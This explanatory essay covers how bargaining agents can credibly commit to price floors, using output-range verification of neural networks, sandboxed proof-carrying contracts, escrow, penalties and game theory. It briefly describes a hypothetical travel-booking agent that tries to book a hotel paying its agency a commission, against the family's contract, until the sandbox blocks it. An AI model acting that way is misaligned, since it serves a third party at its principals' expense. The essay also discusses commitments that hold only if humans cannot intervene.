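A certificate and an attested offer are evidence about a network, but the buyer cares about the seller, who might still sell for less by some other means. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through.

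### Two sellers with the same certificate

Suppose the workshop and a second seller run the same network and publish the same proof that its offers never fall below 88. The workshop's reservation value is 88, and the second seller's is 80. The deadline is near, and the buyer's last bid is 85. Accepting would leave the workshop 3 worse off than no deal, so it will refuse. The second seller would gain 5 by accepting, and it can switch the network off to do so. The proof would still be true because it only concerns the network's weights.

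Game theorists test such a floor by asking whether each step of a plan is still in the actor's interest when the time comes to take it. A plan that passes is called a subgame perfect equilibrium. The workshop's refusal passes and the second seller's fails. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in its research agenda on conflict and cooperation between AI systems, describes ways to make a threat credible when it would otherwise fail this test. The seller can remove the option of backing down or attach a penalty to it, and a seller that bargains repeatedly can build a record of keeping its word. Publishing a certificate does not do any of these things by itself.

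### The argument in six premises

For a certificate to commit the seller to a floor c, all of the following must hold:

1. The bound is sound, so the network's price is at least c for every input in the region X.
2. X contains every situation that will arise.
3. The network's output is the offer that the seller actually makes.
4. The seller cannot close a deal by another route.
5. Nobody will replace, retrain or override the network before the negotiation ends.
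6. The buyer knows all this.

If all six premises are true, the seller can't sell below c and the buyer knows it. Output-range analysis establishes only the first, and even that can fail because of a verifier bug or rounding. The best remedy is a certificate with a small safety margin that the buyer checks independently. The other premises depend on the software around the network, the market and the seller.

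### Situations outside the region

Suppose a policy's offer is 88 + 2t, where t is the number of rounds left and runs from 0 to 10. A verifier can easily prove a floor of 88. If the two sides then agree to an extra round, and the platform records it as t = −1, the offer falls to 86. The proof is still correct, but it covers only values of t from 0 to 10.

The seller's software should therefore refuse to act on any input outside X. Some failed calculations produce a special value called "not a number", and every comparison between it and a limit is false. A check that rejects inputs for being too low or too high would let this value through, so the software should instead accept an input only when it is at least the lower limit and at most the upper limit.

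Refusing to act can lose the seller a sale. The alternative is to move any input outside its interval to the nearest end, so that the policy treats the extra round as t = 0 and offers 88. The floor then holds for every numerical input, but the policy is responding to a state that isn't the real one.

The reservation value can change without any change in the policy's inputs. If the dealer raises its promise for the lathe from 88 to 95, the workshop's reservation value rises too, and a proven floor of 88 no longer rules out offers below it. A designer who expects such changes can make the reservation value r an input, treat the offer minus the reservation value, y − r, as a single output, and prove that it is never negative.

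### From the output to the offer

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda imagines two robots that play a game once. Each can read the other's program, but they move by pressing buttons, and nothing guarantees that a robot presses the button its program chose. The agenda calls this a "credibility gap". In a seller's system, anything between the network and the buyer can create this gap, such as code that takes 5% off for cash. Attestation can close it if the attested program includes that code and sends the final message itself.

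Another repair is to check each action just before it takes effect. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system in which two parties sign a contract written in a formal language. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. With each tool call, it must supply a proof that the call keeps the contract's clauses true. The Airlock itself determines what must be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

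In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most 2,000 euros, using only hotels that an agreed procedure has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't happen, even though the Airlock doesn't detect the conflict of interest. They prove that the clauses hold for any agent, including a malicious one, provided that the Airlock works as described and the contract's models of the tools are accurate.

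For a seller, the clause would require a price of at least 88. The proof then amounts to the simple price check described earlier, except that the seller can't send an offer that bypasses it.

### Accepting a bid of 80

Bargaining agents also answer the other side's bids. A proof that a policy never asks for less than 88 doesn't rule out that it will accept a bid of 80.

Suppose the network has two further outputs, an accept score A and a reject score R, and the agent accepts a bid when A is at least R. The seller then needs a second property:

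for every x in X with a bid below c, A(x) < R(x).

The methods for bounding prices apply here too. The verifier treats A − R as one output, restricts the input region to bids below c, and tries to prove that A − R has an upper bound below zero.

The difficulty is at the threshold. The scores of a ReLU network are continuous, so they can't jump when the bid reaches 88. If A is greater than R at a bid of 88, it is also greater for some bids just under 88, and the property is false. If the scores are equal at 88, the property can be true, but A − R gets as close to zero as we like when the bid approaches 88. That leaves no margin, so any looseness in the bound makes the proof fail. The claim therefore needs a small tolerance band δ:

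for every x in X with a bid of at most c − δ, A(x) < R(x).

For example, let A − R be 0.2 × (bid − 87.5). The agent then accepts a bid of 87.80, which violates a strict floor of 88. With δ = 1, the claim covers only bids of 87 or less, where A − R is at most −0.1. The proof succeeds if the verifier overestimates that maximum by less than 0.1. The seller could instead put the band above the floor by training the agent to switch from rejecting to accepting at 88.50. The seller could then prove that the agent rejects every bid up to 88, but the agent would also reject bids between 88 and 88.50 that the seller might have wanted.

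If bids come in whole cents, a one-cent band is enough, because no bid lies between 87.99 and 88. The scores would then have to cross within that cent in every state, which requires very steep scores or very tight bounds.

A seller who can change the agent can more easily have it accept a bid only if the bid is at least y(x), the price the policy would ask next. Since y(x) is at least c, the original certificate then covers acceptances as well. This rule needs no tolerance band because an ordinary comparison in code can switch abruptly. However, it prevents the seller from accepting a bid slightly below its next offer when time is running out.

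### Extras, refunds and other channels

A deal may include more than a price. If the workshop asks 90 and includes delivery that costs it 4, it keeps 86. The floor should apply to the value of the whole deal, which here is the price minus the cost of delivery. If the network outputs both the price and the delivery term, the verifier should bound this value as one output, as with a list price and a discount. If the deal has other terms, such as a warranty or a payment date, the seller has to state how much it values each before anyone can prove a floor on the total.

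Analyzing the network's weights cannot rule out price cuts made outside the network. A salesperson could phone the buyer and agree on 85, or the seller could take 90 through the network and hand back 10 in cash.

The best way to fix the phone call problem is to have a third party control the goods. In the travel contract, the Airlock holds the family's passport. Every tool that can send the passport logs the recipient, and the agent never receives the passport's contents, so it can pass them on only through those tools. A neutral warehouse could similarly hold the lathe and release it only in exchange for a recorded payment of at least 88.

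The cash refund is harder to prevent. Ciliberto and colleagues state that their guarantee holds in the real world only if the contract's model includes every relevant change, and a private refund is a change the warehouse can't see.

### Replacing or overriding the network

A single training step can change every weight, and the old proof then no longer applies. The seller can also load a different network or let a person take over. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that if a commitment depends on how an agent's weights were modified, the user can shut the agent down.

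Shutting the agent down doesn't breach a price floor, because no sale takes place. The seller breaches it only by later selling below the floor some other way. A floor is therefore compatible with some human control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents obtain human approval before irreversible or high-value transactions, and that large deals have a cancellation period. A manager who may block a sale but not lower the price leaves the floor intact. But unless the floor also applies to the second sale, the parties could cancel a sale at 90 and agree on 85 instead.

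The floor binds only if nobody can approve a lower price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more control to machines. It also warns that mistaken commitments then become hard to undo. For example, if the second seller loses its fallback and its reservation value drops to 60, a locked floor of 88 makes it refuse a bid of 85, forgoing a gain of 25. An expiry date on the floor limits this loss.

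The seller could make a breach costly by leaving a deposit with a third party, who keeps it if the seller ever sells below the floor. The second seller gains less than 8 by selling just under 88 instead of not selling, so losing a deposit of 8 would outweigh the gain. If only half of all breaches come to light, the deposit has to be 16. In general it should be at least

(c − r) / p,

where p is the probability of detection. The buyer usually doesn't know r. If r can't be negative, a deposit of c/p is always large enough, though for a floor of 88 and even odds of detection that means tying up 176 to sell one lathe.

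If the buyer and the seller sign an ordinary contract, they can agree to cancel it when they both want the sale at 85. The buyer also won't sue over a price that suits it. The penalty has to go to someone who wouldn't agree to waive it and who can find out about the sale.

A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically, can remove the option of cancelling if its code includes no way to amend the contract. The buyer can read the code before relying on it. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the main limitation is the kind of transaction a blockchain can carry out. A blockchain can hold a digital payment, but confirming that a lathe has been shipped requires a reliable source of information.

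*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes two ways to keep a commitment intact after deployment: cryptographic proofs that the device ran as promised, and monitoring backed by penalties. The paper cautions against trusting a single central mediator, citing antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auction. The same concern applies to a warehouse that the seller could bribe. Penalties also require agents to have lasting identities, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name.

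Locked hardware can keep the certified network running until a set date. The lock matters only if the seller needs that machine to complete a sale. If the seller can still sign a contract by hand, they can accept 85 even while the network's offers stay at 90.

### What the buyer has to know

The buyer needs evidence for every premise. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, remarks that the Soviet Union hardly mentioned the system to outsiders. The system therefore had little chance of influencing anyone's decisions. A seller that cannot go below its floor makes the same mistake if the buyer's software can't read the certificate.

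The buyer may also choose not to check the proof. According to the essay, checking a commitment takes effort from the other side, and people have little reason to help someone make a credible threat against them. A buyer who hopes to get the lathe for 85 gains nothing by helping the seller prove that it won't sell below 88. The seller can reduce the effort by providing a short certificate and using a checker the buyer already trusts, or by having a platform check the floor once for everyone.

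The buyer can check a proof, but it also needs to know that no salesperson will call, and it can't inspect every phone line to confirm that. It can check that the warehouse has the lathe, which is another reason to prefer custody to a promise about which channels the seller will use.

### Whether reading a network is enough

Researchers disagree about how much one party can learn about another's commitments by inspecting its software. The case for inspection starts with program games, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both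 cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

This solution is brittle. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the early constructions depend on exact matches between programs. Two networks that make identical offers would fail the match if they differed in one unused weight. A certificate avoids this problem because a buyer can respond to a proven property, such as a floor of 88, regardless of how the seller wrote the network.

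*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full access by modeling players who have only partial information about each other's programs. In its experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation, which the paper also calls collusion. The players were toy programs, and according to the paper, much work remains before the theory applies to networks as large as language models.

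The case for inspection is strong on the narrow question of what a small fixed network can output. The seller has every weight, and verifiers settle questions about policies of this size without anyone understanding how the network reaches its prices. Sceptics doubt that large systems will ever be transparent enough, and the Center on Long-Term Risk notes in its essay that we still mostly don't understand the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The worm is a poor guide to price policies, though, because researchers have its wiring diagram but lack much of what corresponds to a network's weights.

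The sceptics' other objection still applies. The essay argues that even if an agent rebuilt itself to be easy to read, others would struggle to rule out that it had secretly changed something in its surroundings first. Before publishing its network, a seller could tell a salesperson to ring every buyer who walks away. It could also build a successor network with a lower floor. The essay similarly argues that sending a representative with fixed instructions helps only if binding the representative to them is already credible.

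Supporters of inspection can reply that reading a network is enough when its owner is already bound to use it, for instance through a blockchain. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in a later research agenda, likewise gives "subagents that are bound to auditable instructions" as an example of a credible commitment. Both positions assume the binding is already in place. An audit shows what the instructions are, but something outside the network has to keep the owner from ignoring them. For a price policy, the sceptics are therefore right about commitment, even though verification has largely answered their doubts about reading the network.

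### Enforcement that makes the floor binding

In one workable arrangement, the seller locks in a program. The seller certifies the network over X, and the program rejects inputs outside X and accepts a bid only if it is at least the policy's next offer. Attested hardware runs the program and holds the only key that can authorise the release of the lathe. A neutral warehouse keeps the lathe until the sale or an expiry date, and the buyer and seller can't change these terms by agreement. The buyer checks the certificate, the attestation and the warehouse's undertaking before bidding. The certificate is essential here because the hardware enforces any offer the network makes, including an offer of 80.

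The other arrangement locks in a rule that the warehouse, or a system like the Airlock, releases the lathe only for a recorded price of at least 88. The floor on the recorded price holds even if the seller replaces the network, retrains it or negotiates by phone. The buyer has far less to check, and the seller can keep its whole policy secret. For a constant floor on a single price, this is the better choice wherever a third party can control the goods.

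A certificate is then no longer needed to bind the seller, but still useful for planning. It guarantees that the release rule will never block one of the policy's offers. A blocked offer could make the seller miss a sale at the deadline.

Neither arrangement stops a secret refund. The commitment fully binds the recorded price, but how well it binds the price the buyer actually pays depends on the chance of detecting a side payment and the penalty for making one.

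## What credible floors do to a negotiation

Even if a warehouse or a locked program makes the floor binding, the seller has to decide whether a floor is worth having and how high to set it.

The workshop's reservation value is 88. If a buyer values the lathe at 110, a sale creates a surplus of 22, and an even split puts the price at 99. With a binding floor of 105, the buyer still gains 5 by paying 105 and nothing by leaving, so the workshop can expect to gain 17 instead of 11. But a buyer who values the lathe at 100 will leave, and the surplus of 12 that a sale would have created is lost.

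The table compares several floors, assuming that any buyer who can afford the floor pays exactly that.

| Binding floor | Workshop's gain, buyer at 110 | Workshop's gain, buyer at 100 | Average if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (even split) | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 105 | 17 | 0 | 8.5 |

The workshop has to set the floor before it knows which buyer will turn up. On average, a floor of 105 earns no more than having no floor, and it loses half the sales. A floor of 99 does better because both buyers can afford it. A seller with many lathes might still accept some lost sales because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, refusing a low but profitable offer can bring better offers later.

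### Disclosing a reservation value or replacing it

A floor of 88 rules out no sale that the workshop would have wanted. It matters only because the buyer learns from it how far down it makes sense to push. The zeros in the table are the worst case, where the buyer pushes the price all the way down to the floor.

The buyer can conclude from the certificate only that r is probably no higher than 88. The certificate doesn't prove that r is 88, since the second seller published the same certificate with a reservation value of 80. To disclose r itself, the workshop would do better to show the dealer's written promise to pay 88.

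Disclosure can be worthwhile when the buyer has underestimated r. Suppose the buyer thinks the workshop would take 75 and is about to lock in a ceiling of 80. Unless the workshop corrects the mistake first, there will be no sale. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, notes that a negotiator's main aim is sometimes to keep the other side from making a misguided commitment. The truth then has an advantage because it is easier to prove than a falsehood.

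A floor of 105 works differently because it rules out sales that the workshop would have wanted. Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer can't prove this, because it is false, but can "make it true" with an enforceable bet that costs them $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $16,001, the buyer would pay $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to them, so $16,000 becomes their actual reservation price.

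Schelling also thought that people find it hard to commit to an arbitrary number. A union can hold firm at $2.00 an hour, or at a principle such as profit sharing, but hardly at $2.07½. A certificate avoids this difficulty, since a verifier can prove a floor of 88.07 as easily as one of 88. But the same precision makes it harder to retreat. Schelling describes negotiators who concede without losing face by reinterpreting a vague commitment, which is hard to do with an inequality.

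### Steering a policy to its lowest price

A buyer who can read the example policy's weights will bid x = 0, because the analysis that proves the policy's minimum offer is 90 also finds the bid that produces that offer.

If the platform allows bids from 60 to 100, x = 0 corresponds to a bid of 80. A buyer who doesn't know the weights and opens at 95 receives an offer of 105. A buyer who has run the analysis opens at 80 and receives an offer of 90, saving 15.

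If the seller supplies the certificate described earlier, the buyer can use the multipliers that prove the floor to find the input that reaches it, without running a search. When the second neuron is on, the offer in the certificate is 90 plus two terms that can't be negative, 20h₁ and 20(h₁ − x). The offer is 90 only when both terms are zero, which means that h₁ = 0 and x = 0.

This is an inference from a two-neuron example, not a measured effect. In a larger policy, the lowest price may depend on inputs that the buyer controls only indirectly, such as the seller's own last offer. The worst point in the input box may also be unreachable by any sequence of bids. But a buyer who can restart the negotiation freely may find a low price by trial and error, without seeing the policy's weights.

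A seller can keep the weights secret and prove the floor with a zero-knowledge proof, or publish only a clamp that keeps offers above the floor. It can also train the policy to make its lowest offers only in reply to bids close to them. For example, a buyer would then have to bid about 89 to see an offer of 90, and the seller could accept that bid.

### When both sides commit

Buyers can certify ceilings just as sellers can certify floors. If the workshop locks in a floor of 105 and the buyer locks in a ceiling of 93, no price satisfies both, and they lose the whole surplus of 22.

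Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's reservation price, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse. If they bargain by letter, however, both may make binding offers before either letter arrives, leaving no sale. A side known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage, since no message from the other can deter it from committing.

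Vincent Crawford turned these ideas into a formal model in 1982, which the economist Rohan Dutta describes in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012). Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns its cost of backing down, which doesn't depend on the size of the concession, and then decides whether to stick or concede. Each side may gamble that its own cost will turn out high and the other's low. Miettinen and Vanberg report in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023) that when commitments are sufficiently unlikely to hold, both sides make aggressive demands in the model's only equilibrium.

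In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modeled bargaining so that chance, rather than a decision by the negotiator, determines whether a commitment holds. Each side's commitment holds with a fixed probability q, independently of the other's, and a side whose commitment fails is free to concede. The model predicts that both sides will try to claim the entire surplus and will fail to agree whenever both commitments hold, which happens with probability q².

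A simplified version with the lathe shows why neither side holds back. Suppose two uncommitted bargainers split the 22 evenly, and an uncommitted one gives in completely to a committed one. One side's expected gain is then:

| | Other side stays flexible | Other side tries to commit to everything |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 11 | 11(1 − q) |
| Try to commit to everything | 11(1 + q) | 11(1 − q²) |

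For any q between 0 and 1, each side expects more if it tries to commit, whatever the other side does. But when both try, each expects less than the 11 it would get if neither could commit. At q = 0.5, they fail to agree 25% of the time and each expects 8.25. At q = 0.9, they fail 81% of the time and each expects about 2.09. Better certificates and more secure hardware would raise q, so in this model they make both sides worse off.

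When q = 1, however, commitments never fail. If making one also slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff, a bargainer who is sure that the other side has claimed the whole surplus does better to stay flexible. One side can then take everything without conflict, although an outcome with a high risk of conflict is also possible.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Both sides know the size of the surplus, commit without seeing what the other has done, and get only one attempt. A commitment is also equally likely to hold whether a side claims a little of the surplus or all of it. A seller who can publish a floor before the buyer commits avoids the problem of both sides committing blindly, but both then have a reason to hurry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of such a "commitment race". In its hurry, the workshop could lock in 105 before learning that the buyer can pay only 100.

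### Penalties that grow with the concession

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the penalty for backing down rises with the amount conceded, and both sides know the penalty in advance. If neither side concedes, they can make new demands in later rounds.

Suppose backing down costs 1 for every 1 conceded, the workshop demands 105 and the buyer offers 95. Accepting 95 would earn the workshop 7 from the sale but cost it 10 for backing down, so it holds to its demand. If the buyer offers 100 instead, accepting earns 12 and costs 5, which may be better than waiting. The more one side demands, therefore, the stronger the other side's commitment becomes. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model has no such effect, and Dutta identifies this as the key difference between the two models.

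Dutta concentrates on equilibria in which the two sides never follow a plan that both would rather replace. In those equilibria they agree at once. If both are equally patient and pay k for every 1 conceded, the ratio of the buyer's share to the seller's lies between k/(1 + k) and (1 + k)/k. For the lathe, that gives the following prices:

| Cost per 1 conceded | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
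| 1 | 95.33 | 102.67 |
| 10 | 98.48 | 99.52 |

As the costs grow, the price approaches 99. If conceding always costs the seller twice as much as the buyer, the price approaches 102.67, which gives the seller two thirds of the surplus. A more patient side also gets a larger share. But if neither side can concede at all, almost any split can be an equilibrium, and so can endless delay.

This suggests that someone designing a floor may do better with a steep penalty than with an absolute lock. A deposit that the seller forfeits in full for any breach resembles the cost in Crawford's model, while a penalty of 10 for every 1 below the floor resembles Dutta's. The theory doesn't guarantee a quick agreement, because the model also has equilibria with delay, and real bargainers seldom know each other's costs.

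### What people do with commitments

People may also commit less aggressively than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena bargain in pairs, with each pair dividing 12 euros. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the pair gained 10 euros by agreeing.

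In one version of the game, the responder could first announce a binding minimum, much like a seller's floor. A self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer would get only 2 without a deal. In another version, both players could commit at the same time. Across both versions, responders' commitments averaged about 6.4 euros. No responder demanded 10, and an equal split was the most common choice.

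In the late rounds, almost every pair in both versions reached agreement. Without commitments, responders still rejected some low proposals. Chlaß and Miettinen think the players cared about reciprocity and equal opportunities as well as money.

The experiment doesn't test the q² prediction, because every commitment was certain to hold. Its results also may not apply to software, because nothing would make a policy trained only to maximise price minus r stop at an equal split unless the buyers in its training punished larger demands.

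Competition may restrain a seller more reliably. Miettinen and Vanberg analyze group negotiations in which each member can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives them less than a chosen threshold. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. If the group can leave out even one member, every equilibrium is efficient, because nobody wants to be the one left out. A workshop with a floor of 105 likewise risks being left out if another seller offers the same lathe for 95.

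In their model, more reliable commitments don't always make conflict worse, which complicates the lesson from q². When everyone must agree, an efficient equilibrium exists only if the group is small enough and commitments are reliable enough.

### Floors that depend on the other side's certificate

A commitment can also depend on what the other side does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an unconditional one can't. A player gives the other a reason to cooperate by promising to cooperate only if the other does, not by promising to cooperate whatever happens.

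A seller could offer a lower floor to a buyer who makes a matching promise. Let s be 1 if the buyer has supplied a valid certificate that it will accept any price up to 99 in the last round, and 0 if it hasn't. If y(x) is the example policy from before, the new policy could be

y(x, s) = y(x) + 15 − 6s.

Since y(x) is never below 90, the floor is 105 for a buyer without a certificate and 99 for a buyer with one. The verifier treats these as two separate claims:

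- for every x in X, y(x, 0) ≥ 105
- for every x in X, y(x, 1) ≥ 99

The same split on the second neuron proves both floors. The verifier has to fix s at 0 and then at 1, because a single proof over the whole interval from 0 to 1 could establish only the lower floor of 99. The code that checks the buyer's certificate sets s, so that code has to be part of the program the seller locks in.

If the condition is a number, such as the buyer's certified ceiling k, the floor can't jump between values. The seller can leave a narrow band of ceilings where only the lower floor applies, like the tolerance band for accepting bids, or choose a floor c(k) that changes gradually and prove that y(x, k) − c(k) is never negative.

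A seller with a floor of 99 may never offer a price that low. The policy above produces offers as high as 119 when s = 1. To be sure of a deal, the buyer also needs an upper bound on the last-round offer. The same analysis can provide one if the policy takes the number of rounds left as an input.

### Programs that reason about each other

The buyer's promise may depend on the seller's in turn, which makes the reasoning circular. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* discusses this problem in connection with program equilibrium, the theory behind the program games described earlier. One solution is FairBot, a program from 2014 that cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

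Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots don't wait for each other forever. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. When P is the claim that both programs cooperate, each program finds the proof it is searching for, so both cooperate.

Sellers and buyers can avoid the circle more simply if each publishes certificates for every value of its condition, then responds to the other's list instead of predicting the other's behaviour. The workshop's list has a floor of 105 for s = 0 and 99 for s = 1. The buyer can check both floors before deciding which promise to make.

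Program equilibrium makes agreement possible but does not determine the price. Under a folk theorem, suitable programs can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves neither player worse off than they could guarantee alone. For the lathe, that includes every price from 88 to 110. The seller may still write a program that accepts no less than 105, and the buyer one that accepts no more than 93.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* also explains why neural networks fit this theory badly. Feeding one network's weights into another takes a lot of computation, and different weights can produce the same behaviour. The paper instead uses language models to read and write policies as source code, which makes the policies easier to interpret but doesn't prove what they will do. Given enough time, a verifier can always determine whether a ReLU network's offers stay above a floor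 for every input in a bounded box, whereas no algorithm can answer every such question about arbitrary programs.

A more general 2026 model of bargaining between AIs drops the assumption that both sides choose their programs at the same time. Before bargaining starts, each agent can commit to part of its program, gather information or block messages about the other side's commitments. Bargaining begins once each agent knows the other's final program. The model doesn't assume the agents will reach an equilibrium.

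In this setting, a seller could promise to insist on 109 if it can prove that the buyer will give in, and otherwise to accept nothing below 99. A buyer who publishes a flexible policy would then pay 109, while a buyer whose policy provably rejects anything above 99 could still get a deal at 99. Publishing a policy is therefore not always safe on its own. An agent may also refuse to receive messages until its own program is ready, for the same reason that Schelling's letter writers might want to be out of reach. If both agents do this, they again risk locking in incompatible demands.

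### Cooperation and extortion

Commitments can help two sides find a deal they would otherwise miss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an AI system that credibly commits to erasing private information, which people can't do with their own memories. The workshop and the buyer could each report their true limit to such a system. If a deal is possible, it would announce a price halfway between the two limits, then delete both. The buyer who values the lathe at 100 would pay 94, and the two sides would split the surplus of 12. The system wouldn't remove the bargaining problem entirely, because each side would still have a reason to misstate its limit.

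The ability to commit also helps a bargainer take more from others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares commitment to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, which forces the other driver to swerve. An assistant that can commit is more likely to get what its user wants, possibly at someone else's expense, and the other person may trust the user less as a result.

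A price floor is a mild use of this power, because a buyer who refuses it is no worse off than if the two had never met. Refusing a threat can leave someone worse off. The important kind, as Schelling defines it, is a threat to do something harmful that the threatener would have no reason to carry out afterwards, such as ramming a car that doesn't give way. Commitment can also make extortion more effective. Ransomware victims, for example, have more reason to pay if the hacker can credibly promise to restore their data. A hacker could also use a certified policy to prove that they won't accept less than a minimum ransom.

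A commitment can also protect the party that makes it. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock. Similarly, a workshop with a floor locked above 70 can't comply if a buyer threatens to post false reviews unless the price drops to 70. A buyer who knows this has less reason to make the threat.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends research into commitments that the parties can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. An escape clause could let the workshop sell for 99 to a buyer who proves that they can't pay 105. The clause would have to require evidence of the buyer's budget or of what the lathe is worth to them. If a certified ceiling of 100 were enough proof, the buyer who values the lathe at 110 could adopt one and get the discount.
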